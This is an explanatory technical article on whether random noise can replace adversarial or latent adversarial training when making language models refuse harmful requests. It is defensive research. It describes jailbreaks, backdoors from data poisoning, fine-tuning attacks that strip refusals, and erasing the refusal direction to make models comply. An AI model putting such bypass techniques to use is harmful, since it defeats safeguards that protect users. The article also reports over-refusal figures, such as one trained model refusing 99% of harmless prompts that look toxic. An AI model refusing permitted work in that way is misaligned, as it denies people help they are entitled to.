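# Random noise versus adversarial training for language model safety

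## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resist attacks. During training, an optimiser looks for a small change to the network's input or internal state that makes the network fail, and the network then learns to behave properly despite it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard mathematical form for image classifiers. Safety researchers later applied it to language models, mostly to stop chatbots from helping with harmful requests. More recently, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a new way to generate the harmful changes, and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) tries a new kind of training data.

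A method that needs less compute replaces the optimiser's changes with random ones. Suppose a developer takes two copies of the same chat model and fine-tunes both on the same harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. While the first copy trains, an optimiser pushes its internal state in the most damaging direction it can find. The second copy's internal state is pushed equally far in a random direction. If both copies then resist attack equally well, the optimiser added nothing over random noise, despite using several times as much compute. If the first copy resists much better, searching for a damaging direction helped. If neither copy does better than a third trained on the same data without any pushes, any improvement came from the data.

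The answer matters for understanding why these defences work, as well as for their cost. The usual explanation is that the search finds internal states that a real attack might produce, and training then makes those states harmless. Equal results from random noise would cast doubt on that explanation.

### Where a perturbation goes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. In the usual description, followed by *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), each token has a running vector called the residual stream, which starts out equal to the embedding. Each layer adds two vectors to the stream, one computed by attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one by a small feed-forward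 network. After the last layer, the model turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The layers between the embedding and the output are called hidden layers, and the contents of the stream there are called hidden states.

A perturbation is a small vector that the training code adds to an embedding, a hidden state or the model's weights (the learned numbers that define its layers). Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so a vector added at layer 8 remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

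Researchers perturb vectors because text is hard to optimise. A gradient gives a direction in which to nudge an embedding, but there is no word a hundredth of the way from "kettle" to "bomb". However, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, real inputs cannot produce every hidden state. They want robustness to bad inputs that nobody foresaw, not to attackers with access to the hidden states. Optimised and random perturbations are therefore both stand-ins for those inputs, and which works better has to be tested by experiment.

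### Refusal and the ways around it

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches an already trained model to decline harmful requests. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical method, in which each harmful prompt is paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, and the loss pushes the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer. Training on a second, harmless dataset keeps the model useful.

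A chat model's refusals can be controlled fairly simply by editing its hidden states. Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions. For each model, they averaged the hidden states for each group of instructions and subtracted one average from the other to get the refusal direction. Erasing this direction from the hidden states made the models begin to comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

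Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean they were identical. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion, as if they all controlled the same thing. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from the one for refusing. "Refusal direction" is still a useful name for a direction that largely controls whether a model refuses, but that direction isn't the entire mechanism.

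Developers want these defences to withstand several kinds of failure:

- A **jailbreak** is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. It may use persuasion, role play, a rare language or a string of gibberish that an optimiser found. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that draw out the forbidden behaviour. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.
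- A **backdoor**, or trojan, is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. Someone can plant one by tampering with training data, and a few hundred malicious documents can be enough, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports. The defender usually does not know the trigger and so cannot train against it directly.
- **Unlearning** is a defence in its own right: training meant to remove a piece of knowledge or a skill. It fails if the knowledge comes back, for instance after a little retraining.
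- In a **later fine-tuning attack**, someone who holds the weights trains the model further until it stops refusing. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, note that this takes very little data or computing power. The FAR.AI talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* treats such attacks as small perturbations to the weights, which is why some defences perturb weights during training.

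### The two objectives

Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the hidden state that a model with weights $\theta$ computes from a prompt $x$, and $g_\theta$ for the rest of the model, which turns the hidden state into an output. The loss $L$ is large when the output is far from the desired answer $y$. Plain fine-tuning picks the weights that make the average of $L(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)), y)$ small. Random-noise training adds a random vector $\delta$ and averages over that too:

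$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Adversarial training puts a maximum where the second average stood:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The two objectives differ only in how $\delta$ is generated. Setting $\sigma$ or $\epsilon$ to zero reduces the corresponding objective to plain fine-tuning. When the perturbation is added to a hidden layer, the second objective is called latent adversarial training (LAT). When it is added to the embeddings, $f_\theta$ is the embedding lookup.

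The bound $\epsilon$ limits the length of the vector, and the problem makes no sense without it. Adam Jermyn explained why in *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), an early proposal of the method in which a "Surgeon" alters the internal state of an "Agent". If the aim is a model that never writes the word "kill", a Surgeon with no limits can always force the word out by shifting the last layer far enough, and the Agent learns nothing useful from losing. Gaussian noise has no hard limit, but in $d$ dimensions its length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. To match $\epsilon = 6$ on a vector of 4,096 numbers, $\sigma$ has to be 6/64, or about 0.09. With $\sigma$ set this way, a random-noise run is a matched-size control, but the noise does less damage than an adversarial vector of the same length because most random directions barely change the loss.

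Jermyn also suggested that the Surgeon could generate its changes at random and keep those that do the most harm. That would still be adversarial training, because it selects perturbations for the harm they do, whereas training on random noise does not. The word "noise" doesn't reliably distinguish the two methods. Abbas and colleagues call LAT a noise-based method throughout their paper, although an optimiser produces its perturbations.

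### The inner search and its cost

Nobody can compute the maximum in the second objective exactly for a large network. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). The optimiser starts from some small $\delta$, computes how the loss changes with each of its entries, takes a step uphill, and shrinks the vector back to length $\epsilon$ if it has grown too long:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha \nabla_\delta L\big)$$

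Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the shrinking operation. After a fixed number of steps, the optimiser freezes $\delta$ and updates the model's weights to reduce the loss under it. "Worst case" therefore means the worst perturbation found in a few gradient steps. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that this is good enough. On small image datasets, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is weak evidence about the hidden layers of a language model, where the loss landscape may be different. Their searches began at random points inside the allowed region, so one can think of random-noise training as adversarial training with zero search steps.

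The search described so far is untargeted. It raises the loss on good behaviour without specifying what the model should do instead. Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted version for LAT, which looks for the $\delta$ that makes one specific harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ most likely. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) includes an implementation that combines the two by maximising the loss on the refusal minus the loss on the harmful answer. A targeted search uses harmful answers, which plain refusal examples don't contain, so for a fair comparison the other runs need those answers in their loss as well.

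Every PGD step requires one forward pass through the model, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. Merzouk and colleagues run 16 search steps and then 4 weight updates on each batch. This takes 20 passes in each direction, five times as many as the 4 needed for plain fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues counted passes over whole training runs and found that their LAT defence needed 9 times as many as plain refusal training. R2D2, an older defence that searches for actual text strings, needed 6,558 times as many. Random noise needs no extra passes. A comparison that gives both methods the same number of weight updates therefore favours the search, because the random-noise run could have trained several times longer with the same compute.

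### Four arms and the recovered share

To tell the effects of data, noise and search apart, an experiment needs four arms. The table lists them with invented results.

| Arm | Perturbation in training | Attack success rate (invented) | Harmless requests answered (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | no further training | 60% | 97% |
| Plain fine-tuning | none | 30% | 95% |
| Random-noise training | random, matched size | 20% | 94% |
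| Adversarial training | found by inner search | 10% | 80% |

A paper that reported only the first and last rows would credit its defence with a drop of 50 percentage points. Here 30 of those points come from the data. Adversarial training gains 20 points over plain fine-tuning, and random noise gains 10. The recovered share is the second gain divided by the first:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{30 - 20}{30 - 10} = 0.5$$

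Half of the perturbations' effect required no search. A share near 1 would mean that the search was unnecessary, and a share near 0 would mean that noise had almost no effect. The share can also rise above 1, or fall below 0 if noise makes matters worse.

This share is hard to estimate reliably. If each arm in the invented example faced 200 attack prompts, the 95% interval for the share would run from about one sixth to five sixths, treating the arms as independent. That interval reflects only sampling error, not variation between training runs. When adversarial training barely beats plain fine-tuning, the share's denominator is close to zero, which makes the share meaningless.

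Published experiments seldom have all four arms. The main jailbreak comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues includes the original model, plain refusal training and several adversarial variants, but no random noise. Casper and colleagues trained with both adversarial perturbations and random ones of the same length, and the random ones usually did worse. However, their three methods did not include plain fine-tuning.

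The last column of the table matters as much as the one before it, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Merzouk and colleagues tested for over-refusal with harmless prompts that look toxic. Their original model refused 53% of these prompts, their own variant refused 66%, and a model trained with standard LAT refused 99% at a comparable attack success rate. The prompts are deliberately difficult and the team was promoting a rival method, but the gap is too large to dismiss. General benchmarks can miss over-refusal entirely. In the Llama-3-8B experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the adversarially trained model still complied with 99.8% of ordinary harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 0.638 to 0.613.

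In the invented table, adversarial training beat random noise by refusing many more harmless requests. Suppose the experimenters increase the noise until the noise-trained model also answers only 80% of harmless requests, and its attack success rate falls to 12%. The recovered share is then 18/20, or 0.9, with the same model, data and search as before. Casper and colleagues address this by training with each method at several perturbation sizes, saving checkpoints during training, and plotting robustness against ordinary performance for every checkpoint. One method clearly beats another only if it is more robust at the same level of ordinary performance.

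## Why random and worst-case perturbations of equal size differ

A random vector does less damage than an adversarial one of the same length, because little of it lies along the directions that affect the loss. The gap depends on the fraction of directions that matter.

### The local picture

Write $h$ for a hidden state with $d$ entries and $L(h)$ for the loss as a function of it, with the weights held fixed. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

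$$L(h+\delta) \approx L(h) + \nabla L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along $d$ perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum.

A Gaussian perturbation is as likely to point downhill as uphill, so on average the slope term vanishes. The entries of $\delta$ are independent, each with variance $\sigma^2 = \epsilon^2/d$, so only the diagonal of $H$ contributes:

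$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(h+\delta)] - L(h) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H) = \frac{\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{2d}$$

A random perturbation of length $\epsilon$ increases the loss $L$ on average by about $\epsilon^2/2$ times the average curvature. The worst perturbation of the same length points along the gradient and adds about $\epsilon\|\nabla L\|$. Where the gradient is zero, the worst perturbation follows the direction of greatest curvature and adds about $\epsilon^2\lambda_{\max}/2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

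The gradient does not appear in the noise formula because noise moves down the slope as often as up, however steep the slope is. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the damage from a gradient step but cuts the average damage from noise to a quarter.

Researchers added noise to training data long before they worried about attacks, because it reduced overfitting. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained what it does. Take a network with outputs $y_k(x)$ that trains on squared error, and add small noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each input. Expanding the outputs as above gives the ordinary error plus $\sigma^2$ times two terms. One sums the squared first derivatives of the outputs. The other multiplies their second derivatives by the remaining error. Bishop credits this much to earlier work by Webb. The second-derivative term is a nuisance, because it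 can be negative without limit. Bishop showed that it drops out: at the minimum, the network's output already equals the average target for each input, up to a correction of order $\sigma^2$, so the term only matters at order $\sigma^4$. The remaining penalty is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

averaged over the data. Training with a little noise is therefore plain training plus a penalty on the network's total sensitivity, with every input direction counting equally. Bishop derived a weighted version for cross-entropy, the kind of loss that language models use. The argument works just as well for noise in a hidden layer.

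Random noise thus penalises the total curvature across all directions, while the worst-case search penalises the maximum curvature in any one direction, so the two can steer training towards different networks. Suppose two networks have the same ordinary loss and no gradient. In network A, the curvature is 100 in one direction and zero in all others. In network B, it is 1 in each of 400 directions. The noise penalty is proportional to the total, which is 100 for A and 400 for B, so random-noise training favours A. The worst-case penalty is proportional to the maximum, which is 100 for A and 1 for B, so adversarial training favours B. Increasing the noise multiplies the noise penalties of both networks by the same factor, so random-noise training still favours A.

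In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved a version of this for perturbed weights. They studied sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method meant to improve accuracy on new data. SAM moves the weights a short step up the gradient before computing each update. Among weight settings that fit the training data equally well, penalising the worst direction selects the one with the smallest top eigenvalue, while penalising the average direction selects the one with the smallest trace.

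They also found an exception, which is that SAM minimises the trace, as noise would, when it processes one example at a time. In their setting, each example has only one sensitive direction, so its largest curvature and its total curvature are equal. An optimiser can also miss the worst direction. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Luo, Truong and colleagues, 2025) found that SAM's gradient step often aligns poorly with the direction of greatest curvature. The formulas above therefore give an upper limit on the advantage of a real search, which takes only a few steps.

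### How many directions matter

Suppose now that the gradient is zero and the loss has the same curvature $\lambda$ in $k$ directions and none in the rest. Noise of length $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon^2 k\lambda/2d$ on average, and the worst perturbation adds $\epsilon^2\lambda/2$, which is $d/k$ times as much. Damage grows with the square of the length, so noise has to be $\sqrt{d/k}$ times longer to do equal damage. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries:

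| Sensitive directions ($k$) | Damage of worst perturbation relative to noise of equal length | How many times longer noise must be for equal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 64 | 64 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 2 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 |

If the curvatures are unequal but none is negative, $\mathrm{tr}(H)/\lambda_{\max}$ takes the place of $k$.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) studies vectors that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. It estimates that 86% to 94% of a random perturbation falls in directions that have no effect on the output. This implies that $k/d$ is at most 0.06 to 0.14, so noise would need to be at least 2.7 to 4.1 times longer than a worst-case perturbation to have the same effect. The true factor is probably larger, because the remaining directions are unlikely to matter equally. For a single behaviour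 such as refusal, which one direction largely controls, the effective $k$ could be much smaller.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2024) measured the corresponding gap for weights in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. To raise a trained image classifier's training loss by a given amount, random perturbations of its weights had to be about 100 times longer than gradient-based ones. In the simple picture above, a factor of 100 means that about one direction in 10,000 matters.

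Random changes can still do harm if they fall mostly in directions that matter. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that random changes to prompts substantially reduced performance even though they preserved the meaning. It attributes this to the features for each task spanning only four or five principal components (the directions in which they vary most). A random change within so few dimensions is likely to fall in a direction that matters. Gaussian noise in a hidden layer, by contrast, spreads over all $d$ directions, including those that don't matter.

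Chosen changes also do more damage than random ones when the perturbation is made of text. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, with random replacements at the same positions. HotFlip raised average loss more than random replacement in all six language models tested, both with 5% and with 30% of tokens replaced. The experiment measured damage to models that were already trained, so it does not show that training on the more damaging changes would make a model more robust.

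### Why drawing many random vectors doesn't help much

A developer could try to avoid computing gradients by drawing many random perturbations and keeping the worst, as Jermyn suggested for LAT. This search is very inefficient in high dimensions. The first-order effect of a random vector of length $\epsilon$ is about $\epsilon\|\nabla L\|\,z/\sqrt{d}$, where $z$ is a standard normal draw. With $d = 4{,}096$, a typical draw has 1/64 of the effect of a gradient step of the same length, and half of all draws lower the loss.

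The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so the worst of 1,000 random perturbations has 3.24/64, or about 5%, of the gradient step's first-order effect. The worst of a million would have less than 8%. Testing 1,000 perturbations takes 1,000 forward passes, while the gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass.

Perturbing several tokens at once widens the gap. If the training code perturbs 100 token positions that matter equally, the effective dimension is 409,600, and a typical random draw has 1/640 of the effect of the gradient step.

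Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a related bound for classifiers. Suppose that the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, is a flat surface at distance $a$ from some input. If random perturbations come uniformly from a ball of radius $R$ around that input, the chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

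$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{a^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

With 4,096 dimensions and a boundary halfway from the center of the ball to its edge, the bound is less than one in $10^{256}$. If the ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, the bound is still below one in a billion. It only becomes large when $R$ is around $\sqrt{d}$ times $a$, the same factor of 64 as before.

### Linear regression, where both objectives have exact formulas

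For a linear model, no Taylor expansion is necessary. Let the prediction be $x^\top w$, with target $y$ and residual $r = y - x^\top w$, and perturb the input $x$. Averaging the squared loss over Gaussian noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,(r-\delta^\top w)^2 = r^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

The worst perturbation points along $w$ or directly against it, whichever makes the error larger, and changes the prediction by $\epsilon\|w\|$:

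$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}(r-\delta^\top w)^2 = \big(|r|+\epsilon\|w\|\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\epsilon|r|\,\|w\| + \epsilon^2\|w\|^2$$

Both objectives penalise the length of the weight vector. When the perturbations have equal size, $\sigma^2 = \epsilon^2/d$, so the worst-case penalty is at least $d$ times as large as the noise penalty. Setting $\sigma = \epsilon$ makes the noise $\sqrt{d}$ times longer and gives both objectives the same penalty on the squared length. They then differ only in the middle term of the worst-case loss, which depends on the residual.

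The noise objective is the same as ridge regression, a standard method that adds a penalty on $\|w\|^2$ to the squared error. Comparing ridge regression with adversarial training therefore also compares noise with adversarial training. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, using ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress. As they varied the strength of each method, the fitted coefficients followed very similar paths over much of the range. They also proved that, under some conditions on the data and the size of the weights, adversarial training amounts to squared error plus a penalty that grows only with the norm of the weights. Under those conditions, a suitable ridge strength gives the same solution.

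If $\epsilon$ is large enough, adversarial training sets every coefficient to exactly zero, while ridge regression only moves them towards zero. When there are more coefficients than data points, adversarial training with any $\epsilon$ below a certain threshold fits the training data perfectly. Ridge regression does so only in the limit, as its penalty approaches zero.

The near-match doesn't automatically carry over to deep networks. A linear model with one output has a single sensitive direction, $w$, and can reduce its sensitivity only by making $w$ shorter. A deep network can also shift its sensitivity from one direction to many, or the reverse, as with networks A and B above. Tuning the noise cannot make up for that difference.

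### Results from image classifiers

The first direct comparisons of random-noise and adversarial training used image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. Adversarial training with the same attack reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

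They also trained two control networks on random noise. One control moved each pixel up or down by the full amount at random, so its perturbations had the same length as the attack's. That network misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images, compared with 89.4% for plain training and 17.9% for adversarial training. It therefore recovered (89.4 − 86.2)/(89.4 − 17.9), or about 4%, of the improvement from adversarial training. The other control drew each pixel's change uniformly from the allowed range and did slightly worse than plain training, with 90.4% errors. Testing with the same attack used in training favoured adversarial training somewhat, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it.

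Goodfellow and colleagues gave the reason the Taylor expansion suggests, which is that zero-mean noise has an average dot product of zero with any fixed vector. Many noisy images are therefore no harder than the originals, and some are easier. They described adversarial training as picking out the hard examples from among the noisy ones. They also noticed that when hidden layers are perturbed, a network whose hidden values have no upper limit can make them so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer matters. This would weaken either kind of training.

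*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that, for inputs with $d$ dimensions, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's output. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. They also analysed an attacker who picks $m$ directions at random and searches for the best combination of them. The smallest perturbation that succeeds within those directions is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation overall.

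By this formula, searching 1% of the dimensions yields a successful perturbation only ten times longer than the worst-case one. Fawzi and colleagues measured the ratio on four image networks, restricting the search to various fractions of the dimensions. Even at 1%, the average measured lengths were within 10% of the prediction. The formula also implies that 1,000 random draws achieve only about as much as an exact search through ten random directions.

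Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in reverse, to predict adversarial errors from random ones. If a classifier with a flat decision boundary makes errors on a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image, the distance to the boundary is

$$a = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% puts the boundary 2.33σ away. For the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, which have 3,072 numbers each, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a typical length of 5.54. The nearest error is then only 0.23 away, about 24 times closer than the typical noisy copy.

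Most of the test images in the experiments lay close to the flat-boundary prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noise. So a network can look robust because it classifies 99% of noisy images correctly, and still have an error very close to each of them. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the prediction, with boundaries further away than its errors in noise would suggest. Both kinds of training improved both kinds of robustness, but noise training improved accuracy in noise more, while adversarial training produced the larger increase in distance to the nearest error.

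Ford and colleagues concluded that noise training "moderately improves adversarial robustness", which is more encouraging than the 4% from MNIST. The size of the noise probably explains much of the difference. They trained some CIFAR-10 models with $\sigma$ up to 0.4, which gives perturbations about 22 units long, but searched for the nearest error only within 1 unit. Goodfellow and colleagues limited their noise to the size of the attack.

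MNIST also provided an exception to the link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. An adversarially trained network resisted small attacks, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to round pixels to black or white, which made its decision boundary far from flat.

Sutton and colleagues trained classifiers to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and a gradient-based attack changed the answer for about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. When these were up to twice as long as the successful attack, at least one changed the answer for only 0.17% of the images. The figure was 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. Adding noise during training lowered accuracy a lot and did not significantly reduce vulnerability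 to the attack.

Still, 41% is far more than a flat boundary would allow. Sutton and colleagues' bound implies that 2,000 draws at ten times the attack's length should succeed on at most about 0.02% of images. Either the attack often missed shorter perturbations, or the boundaries curve towards the images. In both cases, assuming a flat boundary exaggerates the gap between noise and the attacks used in practice. On ImageNet, whose images are larger (150,528 numbers each), noise at ten times the attack's length changed the answer for only 2.5% of vulnerable images with one network and 1.4% with another.

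Sutton and colleagues also found a theoretical case in which the gap disappears. If there is no margin between two classes, typical points in high dimensions lie very close to the boundary, and the chance that random noise changes the answer no longer falls towards zero as the dimension grows. When there is a margin, it protects the classifier from random noise, so testing with such noise does not reveal the classifier's weakness to aimed perturbations.

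### Why a matched-size control is biased against noise

Ford and colleagues' formula shows how much a model can learn from noise of matched size. With $d = 4{,}096$, the noise has $\sigma = \epsilon/64$. If the model's boundary is flat and it errs on 1% of noisy copies of an input, the boundary is 2.33σ from that input, which is less than 4% of $\epsilon$. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion moves the boundary to about 6σ, still less than a tenth of $\epsilon$. By then almost no noisy example produces an error, so the model has little left to learn from. Adversarial training at the same $\epsilon$ keeps finding errors until the boundary is $\epsilon$ away.

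A matched-size control is therefore a good test of whether direction matters at a given length. It doesn't test whether random noise, which takes little compute, could replace the search for worst-case perturbations, because a developer could use longer noise. That comparison should use the best perturbation size for each method. A reasonable starting point would be to match the two kinds of perturbation by how much they raise the loss rather than by length.

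Li and colleagues found that tuning can make random weight perturbations outperform gradient-based ones. On ImageNet, training with gradient-based perturbations initially gave higher accuracy, 77.15% against 76.77% for random perturbations. They then combined the loss under random noise with the ordinary loss, which kept training stable, allowed larger noise and raised accuracy to 77.82%. They measured accuracy on ordinary images, not resistance to attack.

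Larger noise can also do harm. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes perturbing the weights of image classifiers while training them on adversarial images. Random perturbations had to be 200 times larger than gradient-based ones to flatten the loss by a similar amount. At that size, they made the network hard to train and reduced its robustness. Noise large enough to do damage in the few directions to which the loss is sensitive also disturbs every other direction, and the formulas for small perturbations may no longer hold.

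Random noise should work about as well as adversarial training at the same perturbation size only if the loss is similarly sensitive in most directions. The evidence on refusal makes this unlikely for jailbreak defences. Noise has a better chance if its size is tuned separately. It can then match adversarial training if both methods reduce the same sensitivities, as they do in linear regression, and if the model can tolerate the larger noise.

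Noise training and adversarial training can also score about the same because the test is too easy. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, fog and compression. The ordinary network averaged 76.3%, the adversarially trained one 80.9%, and one trained on noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.1 averaged 81.2%. The recovered share on this test is slightly above 1, although adversarial training was better against actual attacks. With $\sigma$ up to 0.4, the average fell to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's. A language model's defence could likewise look equally good with or without the search if the test consists of old jailbreak prompts that plain refusal training already blocks.

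## Noise on embeddings in ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers first perturbed the embeddings of language models to improve accuracy, not safety. In that work, random noise came to replace the inner search of adversarial training. This does not show that noise can replace the search in safety training, because accuracy on ordinary text does not measure resistance to an attacker. When researchers tested these models on altered text, even training with the search often gave little protection.

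### The first random controls

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, extended adversarial training from images to text. One of their tasks was to classify IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative. They took a single gradient step to find a harmful perturbation and added it to the word embeddings of a small recurrent network. They also fixed the scale of the embeddings so that the network couldn't make the perturbation negligible by enlarging them.

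They tried a second method, virtual adversarial training, which needs no correct answers and so could also use the 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the dataset. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's own prediction, then penalises that change during training. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Control experiments replaced the perturbations in adversarial and virtual adversarial training with Gaussian noise. Plain training misclassified 7.39% of the test reviews. With labelled reviews only, noise reduced the error rate to 7.20% and adversarial training reduced it to 6.21%. With unlabelled reviews added, the error rate was 6.78% with noise and 5.91% with virtual adversarial training. The improvement from noise with labelled reviews only amounts to about 48 of the 25,000 test reviews, which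 could be due to chance.

The trained embeddings suggest why direction mattered. The network had first been trained to predict text, and this tends to place "good" and "bad" close together because they fit into the same sentences. "Bad" was still the sixth-nearest word to "good" after training with noise, but the nineteenth-nearest after adversarial training. Moving from "good" towards "bad" is a very effective way to flip a review's label, so the search in adversarial training tends to find that direction, while random noise rarely points that way.

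*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) repeated the IMDB comparison with new code and found smaller gaps. The error rate was 6.74% with noise and 6.12% with adversarial training. When both methods used unlabelled reviews, the rates were 6.44% and 5.69%.

The cleanest comparison used images. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) uses the same method with zero search steps as its random control. The search has to start at a random point because the KL divergence is at its minimum when there is no perturbation, so the gradient there is zero. The code draws a tiny random vector, computes the gradient at that point, and rescales the result to length $\epsilon$. Computing the gradient amounts to multiplying the vector by the Hessian, which stretches it most along the direction of greatest curvature.

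One such step gave nearly all the benefit. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error rate was 14.18% with one step and 14.25% with four. In a smaller network on the same task, the error rate was 14.87% with one step and 18.56% with none.

The table shows the results that have a plain baseline. DBpedia is a dataset of Wikipedia pages that the model sorts by topic.

| Task | Plain training (error) | Random noise (error) | Inner search (error) | Recovered share |
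|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, labelled reviews | 7.39% | 7.20% | 6.21% | 0.16 |
| IMDB, with unlabelled reviews | 7.39% | 6.78% | 5.91% | 0.41 |
| DBpedia | 0.90% | 0.85% | 0.79% | 0.45 |
| MNIST | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% | 0.43 |

All of these are error rates on ordinary inputs. On MNIST, noise recovered 57% of the search's benefit. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their MNIST networks, noise of the same length as the attack recovered only about 4%. The two experiments used different networks and perturbation limits, and the first tuned each method separately, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference is a reason not to use accuracy to predict robustness.

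*Virtual Adversarial Training* compared random noise with adversarial search on MNIST and found that noise gave a higher error rate and less robustness to the perturbations that the search finds. Random draws can make the training signal erratic, so the paper averaged the gradients from nine draws per update, which made the signal about as steady as the search's at the start of training. It also gave the noise penalty its best weight, which was seven times the weight used with the search. The result fits the earlier argument that stronger noise penalises the total curvature more heavily but doesn't redirect the penalty to the worst direction.

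### How noise replaced the search

By 2019, the usual way to build a text classifier was to fine-tune a large pretrained model. This often overfitted small datasets, and results varied a lot between runs. Two methods used an inner search to address these problems. *FreeLB* (2019) adds adversarial perturbations to word embeddings and trains the model to answer correctly despite them. It explicitly sets aside the security benefits of adversarial training to study accuracy on new data.

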